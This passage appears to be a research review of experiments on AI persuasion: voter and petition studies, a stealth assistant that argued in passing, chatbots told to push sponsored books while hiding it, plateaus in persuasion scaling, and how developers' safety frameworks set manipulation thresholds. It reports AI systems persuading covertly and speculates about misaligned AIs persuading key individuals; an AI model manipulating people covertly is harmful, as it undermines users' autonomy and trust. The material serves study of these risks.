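That ranking depends on their assumption that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, while a chatbot keeps all of it. In their survey experiments, chatbots and advertisements were about equally persuasive, with roughly 5 pp of the effect left after a month. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose median guess was 14%. With the median, the advertisement's effect is 0.7 pp and, at their price of 5 cents a view, each extra supporter costs about $7.

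Chatbots were also harder to scale. The team calculated that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Those votes equal 0.04% of the people reached.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion about real candidates in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), before the 2024 election 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100.

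The chatbots shifted Trump supporters towards Harris by almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* adds that about 1 in 25 people in the United States and 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland reported a change in voting intention. The largest shift was on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. The same method therefore gave very different results depending on how settled people's views were.

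David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that the American effect was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Campaign advertisements are a low bar, since Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found small effects across 59 randomised experiments on political advertising. Kalla and Broockman (2018) found minimal persuasion in 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people.

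The field figures include everyone who deleted the text or ignored the canvasser, but the chatbot figures cover only people who agreed to a conversation and knew the AI would try to persuade them. If 1% of American voters accepted such a conversation and 1 in 25 of those changed their voting intention, the overall change would be 0.04 percentage points.

### An assistant that argues in passing

A company that already runs a popular assistant does not have to recruit anyone, and Velez and colleagues tested that case. Eight weeks of arguments made in passing against each person's view on universal basic income shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the passing arguments shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

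Part of the tenfold difference comes from a lack of opportunity. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. Other subjects would have given it fewer opportunities, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

Because the experiment assigned people at random, the team could estimate the effect on those whom the assistant reached with an argument. This effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Reach therefore explains a factor of two in the gap between the stealth assistant and the open chat, leaving a factor of about five to other causes. The stealth assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some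 of its effect had probably also faded before the final survey.

A company could make its assistant argue harder, but users might object. Even with this restrained version, people were slightly more likely to feel the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, though their actual use did not detectably fall.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after talking with an AI. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

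Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are large, but the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

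Both correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few points. The usual approximation gives intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate link remains possible. The results for individual prompts are more informative. Telling the model to argue with facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signatures by 23.7 points.

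The two effects also came from different people. Attitudes moved mostly among those who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the upper limit of the response scale explained this and concluded that it did not. A supporter who answers 7 out of 7 before and after a conversation adds nothing to a persuasion curve, but may have begun acting for the cause. Attitude change could therefore plateau while AI's power to mobilise people keeps growing.

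As in the donation experiment with professional canvassers, the participants were paid to take part and gave up little by acting. The team suggests that the main obstacle to this kind of influence may be getting people to engage at all, since strategy affected the number of signatures only modestly.

### Buying a book

Shopping is different because the customer starts the conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of ebooks choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

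| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, but its rate was still nearly double the rate for search. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

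Afterwards, participants could keep the book they had picked or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book. The groups did not differ significantly, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that people endorsed the choices the chatbot had steered them to. Little was at stake, since most people preferred a dollar to the book. The chatbot was good at redirecting a choice between similar products, but there is no sign that it made anyone want a book more.

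The five models in the study did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence of another plateau. Each model had only about 80 customers per condition, so the study could have missed a gap of 15 percentage points between two of them.

### Where is the influence?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, the results should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what a late swing towards the bigger spender would produce. Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they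 had spread.

Simon reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. In Forethought's October assessment, Linch ranks current systems between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, with moderate uncertainty. This is lower than laboratory contests suggest, because he gives more weight to his impression of real-world effects than to the experiments. He also defines persuasion so broadly that a system can beat debaters in a text chat and still rank below professionals overall.

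The lack of a visible swing in the midterms is what one would expect if the laboratory effects are real but few people take part in the kind of conversation that produces them, so it is weaker evidence against those effects than it looks. Nobody expected advertisements to move many voters, including those made with AI, and persuasive conversations like those in the experiments were rare. If each of the texting firm's roughly 25,000 conversations had the 5 percentage point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the firm's 2.5 million texts would have gained 1,250 supporters. That gain would be too small to detect in the results of an election whose polls were off by four points.

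So the disagreement is mostly about whether reach will stay low. One reply to the sceptics is that adoption lags behind capability. Convos, an AI texting company, told NPR that it had helped 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but used AI chatbots anyway.

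Another reply is that successful covert persuasion is hard to observe. OpenAI's report covers operations that OpenAI caught, and the texting firms' clients prefer not to go public. On Reddit, nobody seems to have noticed the Zurich team's accounts. But this reply needs some limit, or any lack of evidence could count in its favour. Velez and colleagues point out that an assistant's slant has to appear in its answers, where outside auditors can look for it.

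The reach calculation does not answer the objection that an AI might need to persuade only a few well-chosen people. Persuading one legislator with a deciding vote, or one engineer with the right password, would not measurably change average opinion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI could influence such a person through close allies, constituents and social media at once. No experiment covered here tests anything close to that, so this is an argument about what is possible, with little evidence for or against it.

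#### What would help settle it

Campaigns could randomly choose which voters receive AI conversations and then compare turnout in the public records. If the average effect on everyone contacted stayed near the 0.25 points found for ordinary texts as the models improved, that would support Tadepalli and Simon. An effect several times larger would favour their critics. Turnout records don't show whom people voted for, so testing persuasion would also need surveys or random assignment by neighbourhood.

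A University of Virginia project, *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026), tests AI conversations on WhatsApp during Brazil's October elections. Its participants doubt electoral institutions and are less receptive than most volunteers. A large effect on them would weaken the claim that AI persuades only people with loosely held views.

Regular audits of popular assistants would provide useful evidence about covert influence whether or not they found any. For individual targets, useful evidence would come from investigations of fraud and security breaches that show whether an AI talked someone into doing something that a human caller had failed to get them to do.

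A texting company could now run the most direct test of the attention limit. It could assign each voter who replies to either an older or a newer model and count how many are still talking ten messages later. If more voters are still talking to the newer model, reach grows as models improve, and the 1% in the example would rise.

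## How to tell which limit a flat curve shows

Suppose an older and a newer model score the same on a persuasion test. To find out whether the models, the people or the format caused the tie, researchers can change only one part of the test and check whether the scores rise and whether a gap opens between the models.

If both models move people by 6 points with a written message and by 9 points in conversation, the rise shows that readers of the message had not reached their limit. The models could still be equally skilled, because only a gap between their effects would show that one is better.

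### What each limit predicts

The table gives predictions for two models that tied in the original test, assuming that the tie has a single cause.

| Change to the test | Model limit | Receiver limit | Format limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare people with more and less headroom | No gap in either group | No gap in either group | Gap among people with more headroom, if the scale was at fault |
| Keep the models, loosen the format | Scores may rise, but no gap | Scores stay the same | Scores rise and a gap opens |
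| Keep the format, improve elicitation | Scores may rise, but no gap | Scores stay the same | Scores hardly rise |
| Take away words or time | Scores may fall, but no gap | Scores hold at first, and a gap may open later | Scores fall at once, if that resource was scarce |
| Let the models argue against each other | Neither wins | The better model wins, if opposing arguments cancel | Neither wins by much |
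| Use different receivers | No gap | Gap may open | No gap |
| Use an outcome with a distant upper bound | No gap | No gap | Gap opens, if the scale was at fault |

No single change to a study can distinguish all three limits. Adding headroom or moving the upper bound further away can show that the response scale was too narrow, but if the models still score about the same, the limit could be in the models or the people. If better elicitation doesn't raise the scores, either the people or the format could be limiting them.

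Loosening the format and changing the receivers are the most useful pair of tests. If either change opens a gap between the models, that suggests the thing changed was the limit. If neither does, the models are probably equally skilled, unless the changes were too small or poor elicitation hid the better model's skill.

### Headroom and outcomes

Researchers cannot randomly assign people's starting opinions, so a split by headroom also compares different kinds of people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) draws on an economic theory in which a sender decides what to reveal to a rational receiver. The theory predicts that the sender gains most from persuasion when the receiver starts near the middle, because firm opponents won't change their decision and firm supporters don't need to. If the only limit were a lack of room at the top of the scale, the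 effect would instead keep growing as starting agreement falls.

A peak in the middle is still ambiguous, because a scale that compresses answers at both ends, like the logistic one, would produce the same peak even if opponents were as open to argument as everyone else.

Switching to an outcome with plenty of room to rise is of little use if persuasion barely changes it. In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants click the screen up to 100 times, with each click raising 3 pence for the organisation behind the petition. A persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the team left out a petition on child poverty.

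A new outcome may also depend on a different skill. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in that experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on attitudes and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. So if two models tied on attitudes but differed on signatures, the attitude scale might still have been adequate.

### Format and resources

GPT-4o's larger effect in conversation shows that people can be moved further than a short message moves them, but not how far a better format could move them. An effect of 9 points is consistent with a limit of 10 points or of 40.

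A curve that rises throughout the tested range under the new format could still have a ceiling. The rise is a counterexample only if the people, issues and outcomes are similar in both formats. Otherwise, it may come from an audience that is easier to influence.

Taking a resource away also tests the same explanation. Cutting a persuader from 400 words to 200 should lower the score only a little if people have already moved as far as they will, but should lower it immediately if length is holding the score down. The expert-persuader study found such a drop when it limited AI to human length and speed.

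A handicap usually removes several things at once, such as words and claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the number of words and the number of claims in one statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. That analysis didn't rely on random assignment, though, so the association may not be causal.

Researchers could also loosen the restrictions on the weaker side. The human persuaders could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed them. If speed explains AI's lead, letting the debaters paste prepared answers should narrow it.

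### Rivals for the same person

In elections and fundraising drives, persuaders often compete for the same audience, but each conversation in the expert study had only one persuader. Testing persuaders in direct competition could reveal differences that separate tests miss.

Under the earlier saturation formula with a maximum effect of 15 points, two models with 8 and 12 times the ability needed to reach half that maximum would score 13.3 and 13.8 points when tested separately. Most experiments would miss that difference. If the models instead argued opposite sides to the same person, and their arguments cancelled before the limit applied, the better model would have a net advantage of 4 times the half-maximum ability. That would move the person 12 points toward its side.

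The limit could instead apply to each persuader separately, for instance because the person reads only so much from either side. The two shifts would then nearly cancel, leaving a net shift of half a point. A contest could therefore help show which kind of receiver limit applies, as well as which model is better. The formula leaves out the possibility that people respond to the contest by distrusting both sides.

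### Different receivers

Changing the receiver can reverse a ranking of persuaders. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, four of which the target doesn't know. Revealing two particular facts gets the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but revealing everything leads the target to choose a different one. In the harder version, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and values.

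| Persuader | Success with a rational program | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 6% | 51% |
| Human persuaders | 29% | 34% |

The program responded only to facts that mattered for its assigned values, and it never volunteered information. The human targets had the same kind of assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well. o3's lead over human persuaders could be chance, since there were only 43 and 44 games, but its rise from 6% to 51% is much too large to be chance. Moore and colleagues suggest that people were open to rhetoric and more cooperative than the program.

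A test that used only the program would have placed o3 at the floor, and a series of similar models might have produced a flat curve there. Unlike even a careful person, the program blocks some routes to persuasion completely, so a persuader's failure with it is weak evidence of what would happen with people.

Training can produce a more realistic kind of resistant receiver. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people who learned about AI by role-playing how a language model is trained had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI agent than a control group. If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be. To diagnose a plateau, researchers would need to test both groups with an older and a newer model, and see whether the difference in how often the models persuade people depends on the training.

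### The single-message plateau

The tests only partly show which limit explains the flat curve in the 2024 experiment on 24 models. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for opinions only after the message, so nobody can sort the participants by their starting answers. But the issues they chose make it unlikely that the curve is flat mainly because participants reached the end of the scale.

Later conversations had larger effects, which is evidence against a general receiver limit, although the issues and countries differed. Larger effects alone do not show that the short format hid differences in skill, because the gaps between models would also have to be wider.

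The coached debaters and the slowed-down AI tied, which makes a format limit plausible. The differences between issues suggest that readers matter too. A lasting model limit remains the least likely explanation.

To estimate how much of the plateau comes from the readers and how much from the format, researchers could test an older and a newer model in two formats, such as 200 words and 1,000 words, and measure how much the gap between them grows in the longer format.

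Such an experiment would have to be large. The growth of a gap is a difference between two differences, so it varies more by chance than a single gap does:

people per group = 4 × (2.80 × σ / growth)²

With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting growth of 1 percentage point takes about 12,500 people in each of four groups, or 50,000 in total. Detecting growth of 2 points still takes about 3,125 per group, or 12,500 in total.

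### Simulated receivers

Given numbers like these, replacing the people with AI models is tempting. A simulated receiver costs little and doesn't get tired. Unlike a person, it can also be reset to exactly the same belief, so researchers can show it one persuader's argument and then another's without the first affecting its response to the second.

#### When the skeptic matters more

In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had nine models play both "convincers" and "skeptics". Each took on invented personas, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher. A convincer wrote one argument about a statement from a propaganda dataset, and the skeptic answered five questions about the statement before and after reading the argument. The score measured how much the pattern of answers changed, with zero for no change.

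Four of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A larger convincer brought only marginal gains and sometimes slight losses. The skeptic's size mattered much more. The 7-billion-parameter version changed its answers most, while the 14-billion-parameter version hardly changed them, whichever Qwen model was the convincer. Across all nine models, average scores ranged from about 0.04 to 0.25 depending on the skeptic, but the best convincer scored only about 26% higher than the weakest.

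A researcher who used the largest Qwen as the only skeptic would have found a flat curve close to zero. This looks like a receiver limit, but it could also be a format limit caused by the way Roy measured belief. Roy took the skeptic's answers from the probabilities it assigned to each option, and suggests that resistant models may start with very confident ones. On a logistic scale, a shift that lowers a probability from 50% to 27% lowers one of 99.9% only to 99.7%, so a skeptic with extreme starting probabilities could seem immovable.

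The score is also the same for movement in either direction, so an argument that pushed a skeptic further away would count as persuasive. The convincers could choose whether to support or oppose the statement. The experiment shows how strongly the choice of receiver can affect a curve, but it is poor evidence about which models persuade best.

#### One round and three rounds

Cheng and You also measured direction. Their models tried to move a small Llama model towards a claim on a scale from 1 to 7, in one round or three, using 475 cases from existing collections of arguments.

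| Persuader | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o tied after one round but not after three. The gap between the weakest and strongest models in the table grew from 0.21 to 1.04 points. A format limit would produce this pattern, but the human experiments have not yet shown it.

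How much extra rounds increased persuasion depended on the receiver. Against the small Llama model, two more rounds multiplied DeepSeek-R1's gain by more than five. Against a Mistral model, the gain was 1.48 after one round and rose only to 1.81. Someone who tested only the Llama model could conclude that one round allows almost no persuasion, even though the Mistral model moved six times as far in one round. Tests that change only the receiver or only the number of rounds can miss how the two interact.

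To check whether the Llama receiver was realistic, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts. The reviewers generally found the direction and size of its belief changes reasonable. But a reviewer can find a change reasonable even if they would not have changed their own mind.

#### Belief after every turn

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used their platform, PersuasionTrace, to have human participants rate their belief after every message from the persuader. These ratings can help explain a plateau. If beliefs are still changing at the last turn, the conversation was probably too short, and if they stopped changing earlier, extra turns might add little.

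In one analysis of 84 people, 44 hardly changed their answers, and the other 40 ended up an average of about 44 points closer to the persuader's side on a 100-point scale. Most of that change came early, and some of it later reversed. The split is partly a product of the method, which divides any set of people into as many groups as the researchers request. Answering the same question repeatedly may also encourage people to stick to their answers.

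Moore and colleagues then built a simulated person around a Bayesian network, a map of linked beliefs with a probability for each. For example, someone who believes that short videos damage attention is more likely to believe that social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims, a program adjusts the probabilities in the network, and the language model writes the simulated person's reply.

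The team compared this Bayesian simulator with two ordinary language models told to play the target. One of the six persuaders was deliberately useless and just repeated at every turn that the proposition was true, or false. It ranked first against one ordinary simulator and second against the other, ahead of several frontier models, but last against the Bayesian simulator. A scaling curve measured with an ordinary simulator could therefore be flat because the simulated target gives in to anything.

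The evidence that the Bayesian simulator resembles people is mixed. An AI judge rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the ordinary simulators. But it was only slightly more accurate at reproducing particular people's final beliefs on one topic, with an average error of 0.143, compared with 0.145 for both ordinary simulators. Its update rule also determines how far each message can push a belief, so a plateau in this simulator might reflect only its design.

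#### Why their limits may differ from people's

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared simulated and real changes of mind using 3,016 pairs of replies from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. In each pair, only one reply had changed the original poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply, and they were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some were persuaded too easily and others not easily enough, but the models agreed with one another more than with people.

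Some of those errors may reflect how hard it is to predict any one person. In the PersuasionTrace comparison, predicting a person from someone else with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151, no better than the simulators. But Chen and colleagues also found a systematic difference. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. Simulated receivers could therefore hide the benefit of supplying new information, which seems to be one of AI's main strengths in persuading people.

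Simulations can also produce effects that people do not show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes comparisons in which simulated effects correlated with human ones but were too large. Depending on the model, simulations gave statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so a simulated curve might keep rising where a human curve would be flat.

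Running more simulations does not correct such errors. Moore and colleagues ran 7,290 simulated conversations to rank their six persuaders, compared with 255 completed human conversations in the whole study. The larger number makes the simulated averages more precise, but if the simulated receivers are unrealistic, those averages can still be wrong about people. Simulations are most useful for finding formats and prompts that seem to show differences between models, which researchers can then test on people.

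### Ethical bounds on testing manipulation

No ethical experiment can measure the most that a manipulator could achieve. Researchers cannot threaten participants, exploit a bereavement or keep someone isolated for months. Participants must also be free to leave, while a real manipulator would try to stop them. Researchers are right to impose these rules, but the rules restrict the test just as a word limit does, so a plateau among volunteers may partly be a format limit.

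Informed consent is difficult to get when knowing a study's purpose would change the result. Researchers usually compromise by describing the study in general terms, letting people stop at any time and explaining the rest afterwards. Participants in the PersuasionTrace experiments received a warning about contentious subjects, but learned only at the end that they had talked with an AI.

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to hide their persuasive intent. Participants had agreed to take part and chose to sign, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards, but a debriefing does not remove a signature from a real petition. Outcomes that matter more in the real world are harder to reverse.

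Researchers can, however, find the cause of a plateau without maximum manipulation. To show that a format hides differences between models, they need only a gap of a few points on a harmless subject. They can start with mild tactics and use stronger ones only if the mild ones don't settle the question. They can also choose false beliefs that they know how to correct.

Simulated receivers could replace people in tests that would harm them, but a realistic simulator would also be useful for training manipulators. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter model against one simulated receiver, and it became more persuasive with two others as well. Moore and colleagues warn that their tools could help someone optimise manipulation, and recommend human oversight and limits on permitted strategies.

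Data from people carry a similar risk. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share most transcripts from the expert-persuader study, partly because they contain personal details and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects could be used to train better persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and the measurements behind their results. Outsiders can check the statistics, but they cannot read the thousands of other conversations to see whether AI was more persuasive because it made more claims or because it chose better ones.

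## What flat curves mean for forecasts and risk thresholds

AI companies and regulators use persuasion tests to judge whether a model is safe to release and to estimate when a later model might not be. A flat curve can mislead them on both. A developer may clear a model using a test on which no model could score high enough to be judged unsafe, and a forecaster who extends the flat line will miss a jump in persuasiveness caused by a new format.

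### Thresholds in current frameworks

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model reaches a risk threshold. A threshold can be based on a model's ability, its effect on people in a test, or harm in the real world.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and rated each risk from "low" to "critical". It used the ChangeMyView test as evidence on persuasion, but the test's five-point scale could have kept even a far more persuasive model from reaching the level OpenAI called "superhuman".

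OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm
- tests can measure capabilities that closely track that harm
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
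- nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. It may fail the last one, which requires harm to be sudden or irreversible, because opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back. The measurement criterion is more troubling because a saturated test cannot closely track the potential for harm, so a bad test could become a reason to stop tracking the capability.

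OpenAI has a separate list of research categories for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Persuasion fits that description well but is not on the list. Zvi specifically objected to this omission in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. This approach focuses on real-world harm, so a flat laboratory curve cannot distort it directly. But investigators see only the operations they catch, and harm may be low only because AI persuaders have a small audience. If that audience grew, harm could rise without any change in the models.

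New legal requirements in California and Europe led OpenAI to address manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet those requirements, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. The framework describes capability levels for the other three but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

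The same document does set a threshold for deception, under loss of control. A model reaches the middle of three tiers if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. This threshold concerns ability, and a receiver limit would distort it in the opposite direction, because people catch so few lies that a test with unaided human judges would place even a mediocre deceiver above the threshold. The test also could not distinguish a mediocre deceiver from a brilliant one.

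OpenAI plans to revise its *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision to a model that came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), discusses monitoring, alignment and security but not persuasion.

Anthropic also left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised the risk but thought the capability was too poorly understood to make commitments about. Without a threshold, there is no test result to misread, but a more persuasive model would not automatically trigger new safeguards.

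#### Google DeepMind

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably result. The definition combines the model's ability, its effect on people and the resulting harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

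The effect part depends on who takes the test and how. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises Google DeepMind's published results from nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told the AI to manipulate people about simulated investments, dietary supplements and other subjects. It was least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. A flat curve for supplements would therefore be poor evidence about investments.

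Google's definition covers change "over the course of interactions", which could last months. A test that compares opinions before and after a short session could miss a model that gains influence slowly. The published results also don't cover audio, video, images or AI agents, which Google DeepMind plans to study next.

If Google concludes that a model has reached none of its capability levels, it deems the risk acceptable. In April 2026, Google added lower levels that trigger proportionate precautions for chemical and biological weapons and for misalignment. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that a weak test places just below the manipulation threshold would not trigger these precautions.

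Google's alert thresholds are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level, and they can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. This guards against relying on one number, and it helps if the experts know the test is saturated. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

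The timing of retests may matter as much as the tests themselves. When Google updates a released model, it decides whether to do a full reassessment based partly on the model's size and general benchmark scores, and sometimes on lighter versions of the risk tests. But a model's persuasiveness can change without much change in its size or benchmark scores, and the two versions of GPT-4o suggest that post-training alone can change it.

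#### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks, and they can sign a code of practice to show how they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes manipulation risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers in high-stakes positions. It requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one above the model's current level. OpenAI's public framework has no such tier for manipulation.

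A developer could comply with the wording of this rule indefinitely by using a saturated test. If it set the next tier at 20 percentage points on a test that cannot register more than 15, every future model would stay below the tier. The Code's definition also covers people who never take part in ordinary experiments. A plateau among paid volunteers is weak evidence about ministers or central bankers, who may be harder to persuade but whom a manipulator would have reason to put far more effort into persuading.

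Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry forecast. But if each company used its own test and tiers, they would be forecasting different events, and the combined date would not refer to any one of them.

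### One forecast made three ways

Suppose today's best model has an effect of 10 percentage points (pp) in a short typed conversation, and developers increase training compute a hundredfold. One forecaster extends the logarithmic law from the 2025 conversation experiments, at 1.59 pp per tenfold increase. Another uses the earlier saturating curve, which starts with the same slope but cannot exceed 15 pp.

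A third forecaster accepts the logarithmic law but expects the format to change, perhaps to spoken conversation or to an assistant that people consult every day. Nobody knows how much such a change would add. This illustration assumes it would multiply the effect by 1.45, which is about the gain from replacing a 200-word message with a conversation.

| Forecast | Today | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
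|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic law | 10.0 pp | 11.6 pp | 13.2 pp |
| Saturating curve | 10.0 pp | 11.4 pp | 12.6 pp |
| Logarithmic law, with a new format after the tenfold increase | 10.0 pp | 11.6 pp | 19.1 pp |

After a hundredfold increase, the choice of curve changes the forecast by 0.6 percentage points, while the change of format changes it by 5.9. Under the logarithmic law, a developer who kept the old format would need nearly 700 times as much compute to match the gain today's model gets from the new format.

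The forecasts differ even more on when a model would cross a threshold. If a regulator set the threshold at 15 pp, scores would reach it after a 1,400-fold increase in compute under the logarithmic law, and never under the saturating curve. With the new format, a model with ten times today's compute would already exceed it, scoring 16.8 pp. The regulator would have had no warning from the earlier scores, because they are the same as in the first row.

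The slope is also uncertain. Its 95% interval, from 1.07 to 2.13 pp, gives a forecast of 12.1 to 14.3 pp after a hundredfold increase in compute, and that range is wider than the gap between the two curves. The slope for models with their developers' own post-training was only 0.32 pp, which gives a forecast of 10.6 pp for the same increase, with an interval from 7.6 to 13.7 pp. These are the models people use, so a forecast based on compute alone hardly constrains how persuasive they will be.

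The jump is possible only if people can be moved further than the old format moved them. A receiver limit of 15 pp that held in every format would rule out 19.1 pp in the new one, but a 15 pp maximum caused by the length of the conversation would no longer apply. A forecaster who fits a saturating curve should therefore state which limit produces the ceiling, because the limit can't be identified from the fit alone.

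### Why different studies do not form one trend

The published results come from different kinds of experiment, so joining them into one longer curve could mislead. In the 2024 experiment, a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 pp. In 2025, a typical conversation moved it by 9.4 pp. In most of the 2026 comparisons with human experts, AI moved it by about 13 pp. These three numbers lie almost exactly on a straight line that rises by 3.6 pp a year, and extending it gives nearly 17 pp in 2027.

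Switching from messages to conversations added about 3 percentage points for the same models, which accounts for most of the first rise. The second rise is measured from an average over many models and prompts, some of them weak, to leading models that all used the most effective prompt. The issues and countries also changed.

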